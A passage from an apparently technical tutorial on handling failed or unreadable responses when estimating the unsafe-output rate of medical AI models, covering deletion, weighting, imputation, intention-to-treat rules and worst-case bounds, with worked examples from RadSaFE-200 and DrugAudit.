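In the second, unsafe responses are more than twice as likely to fail as safe ones:

| | Readable | Failed | Share that failed |
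|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 665 | 240 | 27% |
| Unsafe | 35 | 60 | 63% |

The evaluators see the "Readable" column and know that 300 responses failed. Both are the same in the two versions, so any test they run will return the same result, even though the unsafe rate is 5% in one version and 9.5% in the other. Recording more about each request does not help, because one could build the same pair of tables for any subgroup, such as emergency requests from patients with kidney disease. Evaluators also cannot add harm to the logistic model as another variable, because only readable responses have harm labels and the data used to fit the model would therefore contain no failures.

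According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts can sometimes refute the missing-at-random assumption when two or more variables have gaps, but they can never verify it. With only one incomplete variable, such as a single safety label per response, they cannot even refute it. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) explains that checking a model of how data went missing would require the missing data.

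### Inverse-probability weighting

Evaluators who are willing to assume that responses are missing at random can do better than deletion, because they can use what they recorded about each request. Suppose system A's requests are either routine or emergencies. The 100 empty responses count as not harmful, which leaves 900 responses with text:

| Request type | Responses with text | Readable | Failed | Unsafe among readable |
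|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 600 | 100 | 12 (2%) |
| Emergency | 200 | 100 | 100 | 23 (23%) |

Emergencies make up 22% of the responses with text but only 14% of the readable ones. Complete-case analysis therefore gives too little weight to emergencies, the more dangerous group.

*Inverse-probability weighting* restores the balance by letting each readable response stand in for similar ones that failed. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* introduces the idea with six people, two of whom have no recorded age. Students match each of the two with a person of the same sex and stage of study whose age they know. One person in each matched pair has a known age, so the probability of observing it is one half, and that person counts twice. For system A, the calculation has four steps:

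1. Estimate the probability that a response is readable. It is 600 / 700 for routine requests and 100 / 200 for emergencies.
2. Take the inverse as the weight. A readable routine response counts as 7/6 of a response, and a readable emergency response counts as two.
3. Add up the weighted unsafe responses: 12 × 7/6 + 23 × 2 = 14 + 46 = 60.
4. Divide by all 1,000 requests, which gives 6.0%.

When many variables are recorded, evaluators can use a logistic model of failure to estimate the probabilities in the first step. The method becomes unreliable when a group has few readable responses. Llama-3 70B failed on 92.1% of the MATH problems in the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, so each readable answer would have to represent almost 13 answers, and one wrong label would count almost 13 times. Evaluators cannot use the method for a group with no readable responses, because they have nothing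 to weight.

A common defence of complete-case analysis is that, for most regression models, deleting incomplete cases causes no bias as long as the chance of being complete does not depend on the outcome once the model accounts for the other variables (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019, *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*). Epidemiologists often want to know how an outcome varies with those variables, and deletion can be better for this than more elaborate methods. In system A, deletion would give correct rates of 2% for routine requests and 23% for emergencies if responses were missing at random within each type, but it would still give the wrong overall rate because it mixes the two types in the wrong proportions.

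### Multiple imputation

In *multiple imputation*, evaluators use the same information to give each failed response a plausible label. They repeat this several times and use the variation between rounds to measure the uncertainty that the missing labels add.

1. Use the readable responses to model how often each type of request gets an unsafe answer, here 2% and 23%.
2. Draw a plausible pair of rates. With only 100 readable emergency responses, the true emergency rate could easily be 19% or 27%, so each round uses a slightly different value.
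3. Use those rates to draw a label for each of the 200 failed responses with text.
4. Calculate the unsafe rate as if all the labels were real.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 M times and average the results.

Suppose five rounds assign 18, 31, 25, 20 and 31 unsafe labels to the failed responses. Adding the known 35 gives unsafe rates of 5.3%, 6.6%, 6.0%, 5.5% and 6.6%, which average 6.0%, the same as the weighted estimate. The variance of that average follows a formula by Rubin:

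T = W + (1 + 1/M)B

W is the average sampling variance within a round, about 0.56 squared percentage points, and B is the variance between the five estimates, about 0.37. T is therefore about 1.0, and the standard error is one percentage point. Treating one round of invented labels as real would give a standard error of 0.75 points, which is too small. The 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 8%.

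*Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* notes that weighting and imputation both converge on the true rate as the data grow, if the data are missing at random and the relevant model is correct. For weighting, this is the model of which responses fail, and for imputation, it is the model of which responses are unsafe.

### When failure depends on harm

Now suppose system A's emergency answers tend to fail when they give long dosing instructions, and these are also the most dangerous answers. Of the 100 failed emergency responses, 58 are harmful, while both methods give an estimate of 23. Two of the failed routine responses are harmful, as expected. The true total is 35 + 60 = 95 harmful responses, so p is 9.5%.

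Weighting and imputation still give 6.0%, because the readable data have not changed. Both methods correct for the shortage of emergencies among the readable responses, but not for the difference between readable and failed emergencies. The shortage accounts for only 1.0 of the 4.5 points by which deletion understates the rate. The interval from multiple imputation is meant to allow for the missing labels, but it excludes the true value.

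An adjustment can even make the estimate worse than deletion does. If cut-off emergency answers usually stop before they reach a dose, perhaps only 3 of the failed responses are harmful and p is 3.8%. Deletion then overstates p by 1.2 percentage points, and both adjusted estimates overstate it by 2.2. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* similarly warns trialists that complete-case analysis and imputation under missing at random are both biased in general when missingness depends on the outcome.

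Evaluators can reduce this bias with a *proxy*, a recorded variable that tracks the missing label. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* recommends including any available proxies in the imputation model. For system A, a program could check whether the surviving text of each failed response names a drug and a dose. If readable responses with doses are unsafe more often, the model will assign more unsafe labels to failed responses with doses. How much this helps depends on whether doses predict harm equally well in failed responses, which evaluators cannot determine from the readable responses' labels.

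## Keeping every request in the denominator

Deletion, weighting and imputation all use the readable responses to estimate how dangerous the failed ones are. Evaluators can instead choose a value for failures in advance, for example by counting every one as unsafe, and divide by the number of requests they sent. This is an *intention-to-treat rule*, named after a principle from randomised trials. The principle covers only which patients to count, so trialists still have to choose a value for a patient whose outcome nobody measured, as evaluators do for a failed response.

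### What intention-to-treat analysis protects

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial alike except for chance differences, so a later difference in outcomes is evidence about the treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis preserves that comparison. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current reporting guideline for trials, defines it as an analysis that includes every randomised patient and keeps each one in their assigned group. A patient who stops taking the drug after a week still counts in the drug group.

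Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to a drug that has no effect on heart attacks and 100 to placebo. Each group contains 20 frail patients, half of whom will have a heart attack whatever they take. Nobody else will have one, so the rate is 10% in both groups. The drug's side effects cause all 20 frail patients in its group to stop taking it. If the analysts exclude those 20, the rate in the drug group falls to zero and the drug appears to prevent every heart attack.

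That exclusion is a crude *per-protocol analysis*, which covers only patients who followed the assigned treatment closely enough. An *as-treated analysis* instead groups patients by the treatment they received. *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, a tutorial for people who review trials, explains that the choice of analysis depends on whether researchers want the effect of assigning a treatment, receiving it or adhering to it. A careful per-protocol analysis also reweights the patients who adhered so that they represent similar patients who did not. Noma points out that the per-protocol result need not be closer to the truth than the intention-to-treat result, because the two answer different questions.

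Deleting failed responses resembles a per-protocol analysis without the reweighting. It describes how the assistant did when everything went to plan.

### What it leaves open

A patient who stops taking a drug may still come to the final appointment, where the trialists can record an outcome and count it in the original group. If the patient never comes back, the trialists can keep the patient in the denominator but have no outcome to count in the numerator. The survey *What is meant by intention to treat analysis?* concludes that trialists can fully apply intention-to-treat only when they have outcomes for everyone. About half of the published trials it examined claimed to use intention-to-treat, and many lacked some data on their main outcome.

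Methodologists disagree about what intention-to-treat analysis requires when outcomes are missing. Some think it requires filling them in. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a guide for systematic reviewers, treats missing outcomes as a separate issue, which seems clearer. CONSORT 2025 accepts that filling in values makes an intention-to-treat analysis possible, but warns that this guarantees an unbiased result only under strong assumptions. Two trialists could therefore both claim to follow the principle even if one assumes that all the missing patients had a heart attack and the other assumes that none did.

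White, Horton and colleagues (2011), in *Strategy for intention to treat analysis in randomised trials*, argue that trialists worry too much about including everyone. A patient with no measurements after randomisation can affect the result only through an assumption that nobody can test. They recommend four steps:

1. Try to follow up every patient, including those who stop treatment.
2. Base the main analysis on all the observed data and a plausible assumption about the rest.
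3. Test how much the result changes if that assumption is wrong.
4. Account for every randomised patient, at least in those tests.

White and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Alzheimer's trial that used *last observation carried forward*, which assigns patients who drop out their last recorded score. Critics objected that this treats the disease as if it stopped progressing when the patient left. The trialists replied that their analysis was conservative. White and colleagues are sceptical of such defences because a method that is cautious in one trial can favour the new treatment in another. They would rather trialists make the most plausible assumption in the main analysis and save more cautious assumptions for the sensitivity analyses.

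Their advice carries over fairly well to system A. Here, following up means reading the malformed and cut-off text. The main analysis could use the weighted estimate of 6.0% if the evaluators believe that failed and readable responses to the same type of request are equally likely to be unsafe. White and colleagues consider such an assumption plausible when most data are missing because of administrative errors, and implausible when patients leave because their disease is worsening. For an assistant, a provider's rate limit is like an administrative error, while a safety filter that blanks dangerous answers is more like the worsening disease. The evaluators would then test less favourable assumptions about the failures, using all 1,000 requests. They should write this plan before they see any results, or readers may suspect they chose the rule that gave the best number.

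### Missing = smoking

Researchers who test ways to quit smoking often count anyone they cannot reach at the end of the study as a smoker, a convention known as "missing = smoking". The motive is sensible, since people who have relapsed may be less willing to answer a call from the clinic, and leaving them out could make a programme look more successful than it is.

Hedeker, Mermelstein and Demirtas (2007), in *Analysis of binary outcomes with missing data*, describe the assumption as deterministic because it treats every missing person as a smoker. They relax it so that a missing person may be more likely to smoke but is not certain to. The strength of the link between missingness and smoking can depend on whether the person was smoking at an earlier visit. They then use multiple imputation so the result reflects uncertainty about the missing people.

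The "missing = smoking" rule can also bias a comparison in favour of a treatment. Suppose a new programme and usual care each help 30 out of 100 smokers quit. Researchers lose touch with a random 10 people in the programme and a random 40 in usual care. They find 27 quitters among the 90 people they reach in the programme and 18 among the 60 they reach in usual care. If they count everyone else as smoking, the quit rates are 27% and 18%. The programme appears to help nine more people per hundred only because the researchers reached more of its participants. Here the rule understates the quit rate in both groups but overstates the programme's benefit over usual care.

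An evaluator who counts every failed response as unsafe makes the same kind of assumption, probably with weaker evidence. A relapsed smoker has a reason to avoid the clinic, whereas a missing bracket in an assistant's output may have nothing to do with the advice.

### How far the analogy goes

The most useful idea to borrow from trials is to fix the denominator when sending the requests, so that nothing that happens later can remove a difficult case from the calculation. This matters because, as in the heart-attack example, the cases that go missing when requests fail may be the dangerous ones.

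Unlike a patient who leaves a trial but still has an outcome, a request that gets an empty response may have no advice to label. The evaluators can also resend the request for a few cents, although this tests the assistant's second attempt rather than its first.

The causes of loss also tend to differ. People leave trials because they move house, feel better, feel worse or lose interest, and only some of these reasons relate to the treatment. When a response runs out of tokens, the assistant and its settings directly cause the failure. Users of the product may encounter the same failure, which is a good reason to report it as a separate result.

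Evaluations often estimate the unsafe rate of a single assistant, so they have no comparison between randomised groups to protect. Evaluators should still keep every request, because the full set represents the questions they chose to ask and the subset with readable responses may not. Noma makes a similar point about medical studies that use existing health records. He calls "intention-to-treat" an analogy in these studies because nobody assigned the treatments at random.

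Sending the same requests to two assistants is better than randomising requests between them, because it leaves no chance differences between the two sets of questions. Deleting failures breaks this match, because each assistant loses different questions. The analogy with a trial is closest when a company randomly assigns real users to two versions of an assistant. If version B crashes and a backup model answers the user, an intention-to-treat analysis counts that answer under version B.

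### Three rules for system A

*Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data*, a review of the methods literature, lists the simplest ways to fill in a missing yes-or-no outcome. Analysts can assume that everyone with a missing outcome had the event or that nobody did. When comparing a treatment group with a control group, they can also make opposite assumptions for the two groups.

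For a single assistant, a rule of this kind gives every failed response the same value v, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. Putting v in place of the hidden rate θ₀ in system A's equation gives

reported rate = 0.035 + 0.3v

Counting failures as safe gives 3.5%, and counting them as unsafe gives 33.5%. Deleting them gives 5%, the same as setting v = 0.05. Using any of these numbers to estimate p therefore means guessing θ₀, even if the evaluators never say so. The usual confidence intervals are about 2.5% to 4.8% for the low figure and 30.6% to 36.5% for the high one. These intervals are far apart, even though both describe the same 1,000 responses, because each treats the assigned labels as observed.

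Evaluators can also assign no value and report failure as a third category: 66.5% safe, 3.5% unsafe and 30% failed.

The table shows how two changes affect the estimate under each rule. First, the developer lowers the token limit, which cuts off half of the readable responses, safe and unsafe alike. Second, the evaluators repair their parser so it can read the 80 malformed responses, four of which turn out to be unsafe.

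| | Failures count as safe | Failures count as unsafe | Safe / unsafe / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A as tested | 3.5% | 33.5% | 66.5% / 3.5% / 30.0% |
| Lower token limit | 1.8% | 66.8% | 33.2% / 1.8% / 65.0% |
| Repaired parser | 3.9% | 25.9% | 74.1% / 3.9% / 22.0% |

When failed responses count as safe, an assistant can improve its score by failing more often. The lower token limit halves system A's measured unsafe rate, although patients get far fewer complete answers and the truncated text may be just as dangerous. The rule also gives evaluators a reason to neglect their parser, because parsing more responses can raise the measured unsafe rate but never lower it.

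The rule is still correct for failures that deliver no advice if the evaluators want to know how often patients receive harmful advice. Those failures belong in the denominator but not the numerator. The 3.5% is also useful as a minimum, since judges found 35 unsafe responses.

Counting failed responses as unsafe prevents a system from lowering its unsafe-output rate by not answering, but it also counts formatting errors as unsafe outputs. For example, repairing the parser lowers system A's rate by 7.6 points, even though the text a patient would read stays the same.

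The best defence of this rule is that the developer should have to show that the assistant is safe. If a hospital will accept an unsafe rate of up to 5%, and an assistant scores 4% with every failure counted as unsafe, the hospital doesn't need to know what the failures contained. But a score of 33.5% wouldn't establish whether the assistant is safe or dangerous. The rule is therefore better suited to approving an assistant than to estimating how much harm it does.

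Reporting three categories requires no guess, and it shows that the lower token limit raises the failed share from 30% to 65%. But it gives no single number for ranking assistants or checking a threshold. Anyone who needs one has to decide how bad a failure is, and a hurried reader may look only at the 3.5%.

Evaluators can treat different kinds of failure differently. When measuring harmful advice per request, they could count system A's 100 empty responses as not harmful and keep the 200 responses with unread text as a separate category. The report would then show 66.5% safe, 3.5% unsafe, 10% empty and 20% unread. This adds one column to the three-way report and shows how many responses someone could still read.

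### RadSaFE-200: wrong but not unsafe

A radiology benchmark scores failed responses differently for accuracy and for safety. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 openly available models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question under six conditions, including no reference material, clinician-written notes, and retrieved articles.

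Before the tests, a radiologist labelled all 865 answer options. An option is high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, unsafe, covers options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation. The models had to reply with a single letter. If the software could not match a reply to an option, another language model tried. If that also failed, the response became null.

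Wind and colleagues count a null response as incorrect but not as high-risk or unsafe, and they keep all 200 questions in the denominator for every measure. Without reference material, the models averaged 73.5% accuracy, with high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions and unsafe answers on 1.8%.

The paper doesn't count null responses as unsafe because the safety labels belong to the answer options, and a model that chose no option has no label. That is sound for a multiple-choice test, but it means a model could get a perfect safety score by returning nothing. A reader could detect this from the accuracy column, which would show zero, but not from the unsafe rate alone. An average unsafe rate of 1.8% is fewer than four questions out of 200, so a model with only four null responses could have more nulls than unsafe answers.

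By the published averages, the models were wrong on 26.5% of questions, including the 12.7% on which they chose an option that contradicted the clinician's notes. A null response cannot contradict the notes, so at most 13.8% of responses were null on average. The true share was probably much smaller, since answering with a letter is easy. Still, each null lowers accuracy without adding to the safety errors. The study's main finding is that accuracy and safety do not move together, and some of that divergence could come from the scoring rule.

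The rule also matters when a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is taken as final. If null ties for first place, Wind and colleagues record the final answer as null. Suppose 10 of 20 attempts choose a high-risk option and the other 10 are unreadable. The model gets no credit for accuracy, but the scoring is lenient on safety because it records no high-risk error.

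### DrugAudit: counting unreadable verdicts as "No"

In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, the failures were in the judges' verdicts. DrugClaw is an assistant that answers questions about medicines by searching regulatory and scientific databases. Its linear mode searches the databases once, while its graph mode links the evidence, checks whether there is enough, and can search again. The study compared both modes with five other systems on DrugAudit, a set of 3,772 questions with reference answers.

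Two language models, Llama-3.1-70B and gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each answer agreed with the reference. "Yes" earned 1 point, "Partial" half a point and "No" nothing. For DrugClaw's graph mode, 47% of Llama's verdicts and 50% of gpt-oss's were unreadable, compared with 30% and 35% for its linear mode. These two modes account for 3,206 of the 3,933 answers that lacked a readable verdict from at least one judge.

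The main results exclude unreadable verdicts. An appendix reports results under an "intention-to-treat" rule that counts them all as "No". The scores below are for the study's Evidence Index, which weights the judge's score at 40% and citation quality at 60%.

| System | Left out, Llama | Left out, gpt-oss | As "No", Llama | As "No", gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.623 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
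| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.591 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.513 | 0.490 |
| Biomni | 0.489 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.463 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.477 | 0.457 | 0.477 | 0.446 |
| GPT-5-mini without tools | 0.430 | 0.403 | 0.430 | 0.400 |
| ToolUniverse | 0.357 | 0.340 | 0.357 | 0.339 |

Graph mode is the best system when the unreadable verdicts are left out. When they count as "No", linear mode is best, and graph mode falls slightly behind GPT-5 without tools under both judges. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* emphasises that a DrugClaw mode comes first either way, which is true of the index.

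The index makes the effect look smaller than it is, because unreadable verdicts don't affect the citation scores. Dividing the change in the index by 0.4 gives the change in the judge's score. For graph mode under Llama, the index falls by 0.128, so the judge's score falls by 0.32, from 0.685 to 0.365. The same method gives the other judge scores below, with rounding errors of up to about 0.003.

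| System | Left out, Llama | Left out, gpt-oss | As "No", Llama | As "No", gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.685 | 0.663 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.656 | 0.569 | 0.461 | 0.371 |
| DeepEvidence | 0.461 | 0.411 | 0.461 | 0.384 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.401 | 0.354 | 0.401 | 0.344 |

On correctness alone, DrugClaw's large lead disappears. Linear mode ties with DeepEvidence under Llama and is slightly behind it under gpt-oss. DrugClaw stays first on the index under the "No" rule only because its citations score better.

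DrugClaw had delivered its answers and the judges produced the unreadable text, so marking DrugClaw down for this may be unfair. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* attributes the problem to graph mode's long answers, which make several claims at once, and suggests that any other language model using those answers would have similar trouble. That would justify some penalty in a product that passes DrugClaw's output to another model, but not in one where a pharmacist reads the answer.

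The study's figures on refusals suggest that "No" was nevertheless the right value for many of the unreadable verdicts. Graph mode declined to answer 48.3% of the questions, or about 1,820. When Llama gave a readable verdict on a refusal, it was "Yes" 96.6% of the time, because the reference answer also reported no data. Only 917 questions have such a reference answer, so at most about 950 refusals can have had readable verdicts, unless Llama often marked refusals "Yes" by mistake. The remaining refusals, at least 870, had unreadable verdicts on questions that did have an answer, and the judges were instructed to score such refusals as "No". These make up about half of graph mode's roughly 1,770 unreadable verdicts under Llama, and the same calculation gives about half for linear mode.

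So the unreadable verdicts were not a random sample, and leaving them out raised DrugClaw's score by removing many questions it had failed to answer. Refusals are usually short, so this pattern also fits poorly with the explanation that long answers confused the judges.

DrugAudit measures whether answers are correct, and a safety evaluation would need to score refusals differently. A refusal to answer a question about a drug's side effects earns no credit for correctness, but it contains no harmful advice. If the judges had been looking for harm, those 870 refusals should have been labeled safe, and counting every unreadable verdict as unsafe would have mislabeled all of them. The other half of the unreadable verdicts could have gone either way under both measures. Rerunning the judges on the stored answers might settle many of these cheaply, since the whole study spent only about $600 on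 language models.

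## Worst-case bounds on the unsafe rate

Counting all of system A's failed responses as safe gives an unsafe rate of 3.5%, and counting them all as unsafe gives 33.5%. Using either figure alone as an estimate of p means guessing how many of the failures were harmful, but the range between them requires no guess because it covers every possibility from none to all.

### Deriving the bounds

In the equation p = (1 − f)θ₁ + fθ₀, the hidden rate θ₀ is the only term that evaluators cannot estimate. It is a share, so it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in each extreme gives

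(1 − f)θ₁ ≤ p ≤ (1 − f)θ₁ + f

The two ends differ by f, so the range is exactly as wide as the failure rate.

Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, presented this bound as new to economics. The bound works for any outcome with known limits, which a yes/no label has by definition. Manski's 1988 discussion paper of the same title suggests that economists may have overlooked it partly because they were preoccupied with wages, which have no obvious upper limit.

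The discussion paper illustrates the bound with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and found 64 of them again six months later, of whom 21 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had a home, the share with a home is 21/106, or 20%. If all of them did, it is 63/106, or 59%. Leaving out the missing men would give 33%. The researchers found only 14 of the 31 women again, a smaller share than of the men, so the range for women is wider, from 10% to 65%.

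These bounds are *sharp*, which means that the data alone cannot justify a narrower range. System A's 700 labels are consistent with any number of harmful responses, from 0 to 300, among its 300 failures. An evaluator who reported 4% to 30% would be claiming that between 5 and 265 of the failures are harmful, and the labels support neither limit. The bounds also depend on the labels being correct. If the judge overlooked some harmful advice in the readable responses, the true rate could lie outside the range.

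A larger sample makes the estimate of each bound more precise but does not narrow the gap between them. That gap depends only on the failure rate, so evaluators know it once they have counted the failures.

Recording more about each request doesn't narrow the overall range either, but it can show where the uncertainty is. Consider system A's 900 responses with text:

| Request type | Responses with text | Readable and unsafe | Failed | Range for the unsafe rate |
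|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 12 | 100 | 1.7% to 16.0% |
| Emergency | 200 | 23 | 100 | 11.5% to 61.5% |

The two rows add up to between 35 and 235 harmful responses, the same range as without the split. But the evaluators can now see that the harmful rate is much less certain for emergencies than for routine requests. Manski found a similar pattern among the homeless men. Those who had earned more were harder to find again, so the range widened from 24–55% for men whose best job had paid $50 a week to 23–66% for those who had earned $600.

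### What narrows the range

Evaluators can narrow the range only by adding a fact or an assumption about the failures. The table shows how several such additions would change the range for system A.

| What the evaluators add | Range for p |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% to 33.5% |
| The 100 empty responses contained no advice | 3.5% to 23.5% |
| Failed responses are at least as dangerous as readable ones | 5.0% to 33.5% |
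| The empty responses contained no advice, and the other 200 failures are at least as dangerous as readable responses | 4.5% to 23.5% |
| The empty responses contained no advice, and at most 23% of the other 200 failures are harmful | 3.5% to 8.1% |

Inspecting the empty responses is the easiest way to narrow the range. It lowers the upper bound by ten percentage points, but only for evaluations that do not count harm from a missing response. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) similarly separates types of missing data to get tighter bounds on HIV prevalence in Malawi.

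Economists call a one-sided assumption such as θ₀ ≥ θ₁ *monotonicity*. It makes the readable-only rate a lower bound on p, because replacing θ₀ with the smaller θ₁ in the equation gives p ≥ θ₁. An evaluator could defend the assumption for system A by arguing that complicated cases produce both long answers and dangerous ones. The assumption would be wrong if most cut-off answers stop before they reach a dose. Once the evaluators know that the empty responses are harmless, applying the assumption to all 300 failures requires at least 15 of the 200 with text to be harmful, a rate of 7.5%. It is more natural to compare only those 200 with the readable responses, which requires at least 10 harmful ones and gives the 4.5% in the table.

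*More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* studies related assumptions that rank groups of cases instead of setting them equal. For example, evaluators could assume that answers to emergencies are unsafe at least as often as answers to routine requests. Few people would object to this assumption, but it does not narrow the ranges for system A, because both ends of the range for emergencies are already higher than those for routine requests.

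A ceiling on the hidden rate is more powerful. If θ₀ is at most c, the upper end of the range falls to (1 − f)θ₁ + fc. Among readable responses, answers to emergencies had the highest unsafe rate, at 23%. If the rate among the 200 failures with text is no higher than that, at most 46 of them are harmful and p is at most 8.1%. System A would then meet a limit of 10%, but only under this assumption. If 58 of the failed emergency answers and two of the failed routine ones were harmful, as in an earlier example, the true rate would be 9.5%, which is above the upper end of the range.

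An *instrument* is something that changes how often responses fail but has no connection with whether they are harmful. Suppose evaluators randomly assign requests to two token limits, Z = low and Z = high. Their *exclusion condition* is that the limit affects only whether they can read an answer:

P(Y = 1 | Z = low) = P(Y = 1 | Z = high)

Both groups then have the same unsafe rate, which must lie in both groups' ranges, so the evaluators can keep the overlap. For example, suppose 1,000 requests at system A's current limit give a range of 3.5% to 33.5%. Another 1,000 at a higher limit produce no cut-off answers, 180 failures and 50 readable unsafe responses, which gives 5% to 23%. The overlap is also 5% to 23%, so testing only the higher limit would have given the same range. This usually happens when raising the limit makes some failed responses readable and causes no new failures. The overlap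 is more useful when each setting produces readable responses to some requests that fail under the other.

Whether the exclusion condition holds depends on how Y is defined. If Y is whether the assistant's full answer would be harmful, a token limit that the assistant has no information about should satisfy the condition. If Y is whether the delivered text is harmful, the limit can change Y directly, for instance by cutting off a kidney disease warning that follows an ibuprofen dose. The condition also fails if the assistant has information about the limit and writes shorter answers to fit.

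For delivered text, a better instrument would act on the judge. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) note in *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* that survey researchers have used the number of attempts to reach a person as an instrument, assuming that this number is random and unrelated to the person's answer. Evaluators could similarly randomise how many times they rerun a judge whose verdict was unreadable. This would narrow only the part of the range that comes from unreadable verdicts.

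*Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* compares Manski's condition, that the average outcome is the same at every value of the instrument, with a model that also describes how cases are selected. The model's assumptions imply Manski's condition, so they are harder to satisfy.

### Adding sampling error

Both ends of the range are proportions estimated from a sample, 35 out of 1,000 at the lower end and 335 out of 1,000 at the upper. The standard error of a proportion q from N independent requests is √(q(1 − q)/N), which is 0.58 percentage points for the lower end and 1.49 for the upper.

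A 95% interval that covers the whole range extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from 2.4% to 36.4%. Evaluators usually want to cover p, which is a single number within the range, and Imbens and Manski (2004) showed that a slightly shorter interval is enough. If the range is wide, p can be close to only one end at a time, so an error at the other end cannot exclude it. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives their formula. With L and U for the estimated ends and s_L and s_U for their standard errors, the interval runs from

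L − Z × s_L to U + Z × s_U

where Z solves

Φ(Z + (U − L) / max(s_L, s_U)) − Φ(−Z) = 0.95

and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For system A:

1. The range is 30 points wide and the larger standard error is 1.49 points, so the ratio is about 20.
2. Φ(Z + 20) is practically 1, which leaves Φ(−Z) = 0.05 and Z = 1.645.
3. The lower limit is 3.5 − 1.645 × 0.58, or 2.5%.
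4. The upper limit is 33.5 + 1.645 × 1.49, or 36.0%.

Sampling error therefore adds about 3.4 points to a range that was already 30 points wide.

Z rises as failures become rarer. If system A had 35 readable unsafe responses and only 10 failures, Z would be about 1.65. With 3 failures it would be about 1.77, and with none it would be the usual 1.96. An evaluator who always used 1.645 would get too short an interval when the ends nearly meet. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, credits Imbens and Manski with pointing out this problem.

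Imbens and Manski's solution requires the estimated width to become unusually precise as the true width approaches zero. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) explains that most bounds for missing data meet this condition and advises researchers to check it before they see the data. Failure rates meet it because an assistant that never fails has an observed failure rate of exactly zero. Imbens and Manski also have a version for studies in which the missing share is known in advance. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), both versions gave nearly identical intervals.

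**Few or no unsafe responses.** The standard-error formula is unreliable when unsafe responses are very rare. If there are none, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluators had proved the assistant safe. An exact upper limit avoids this problem. It is the highest true rate at which such a low count would not be surprising. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no unsafe response in n requests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of q ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

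The rule is easy to misuse when responses fail. If none of system A's 700 readable responses had been unsafe, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the readable-only rate is below 3/700, or 0.43%. They could not say this about p, which might still be 30%. In the worst case every failure counts as an unsafe response, so the rule applies to p only if nothing failed. The table gives the exact 95% upper limit for 1,000 requests with no readable unsafe response:

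| Failed responses | Worst-case upper limit for p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 1.7% |

If three responses in a thousand fail, the limit more than doubles. Evaluations of very rare harms therefore need a failure rate close to zero, even though the same three failures would hardly affect system A.

**Repeated prompts.** The calculations so far treat all 1,000 requests as independent. Suppose instead that the evaluators sent 200 different prompts five times each. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 1,000 separate prompts would. The evaluators can handle this by resampling:

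1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep all five responses to each.
2. Calculate both ends of the range from that draw.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

These percentiles match a Z of 1.645. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard errors grow by a factor of about 1.7, and system A's interval widens to roughly 1.8% to 37.8%.

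### The largest tolerable failure rate

Evaluators can also turn the bound around and ask how many failures they can afford. Suppose a hospital accepts an assistant only if its unsafe rate is at most τ. The assistant is certain to pass, sampling error aside, if the upper end of the range is no higher than τ:

(1 − f)θ₁ + f ≤ τ

Moving θ₁ to the right leaves f(1 − θ₁) ≤ τ − θ₁, so

f ≤ (τ − θ₁) / (1 − θ₁)

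With a limit of 10% and a readable-only rate of 5%, the largest tolerable failure rate is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%.

| Readable-only rate | Limit of 5% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| 3% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 0% | 5.3% |

The tolerable failure rate is never higher than the limit on the unsafe rate. System A, with 30% failures, could not pass a 10% limit in the worst case even if all of its readable responses were safe.

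Sampling error makes the requirement stricter. With 1,000 requests, the upper 95% limit stays below 10% only if unsafe and failed responses together number at most 84. If the readable-only rate is 5%, the failure rate can then be at most about 3.6%. Evaluators can do this calculation before the main test, using a small pilot to guess θ₁. If the pilot produces too many failures, they can fix the parser or the token limit.

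### Two evaluations that report bounds

Worst-case bounds appear in two recent evaluations of language models outside medicine. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model chooses correctly between acting, asking a question and proposing to relax a constraint, for instance when several people are choosing an apartment together. GPT-OSS-120B ran out of tokens on 185 of 8,640 tasks. The table shows its scores with these truncated responses counted as wrong, excluded, and counted as correct.

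| Measure | Counted as wrong | Left out | Counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
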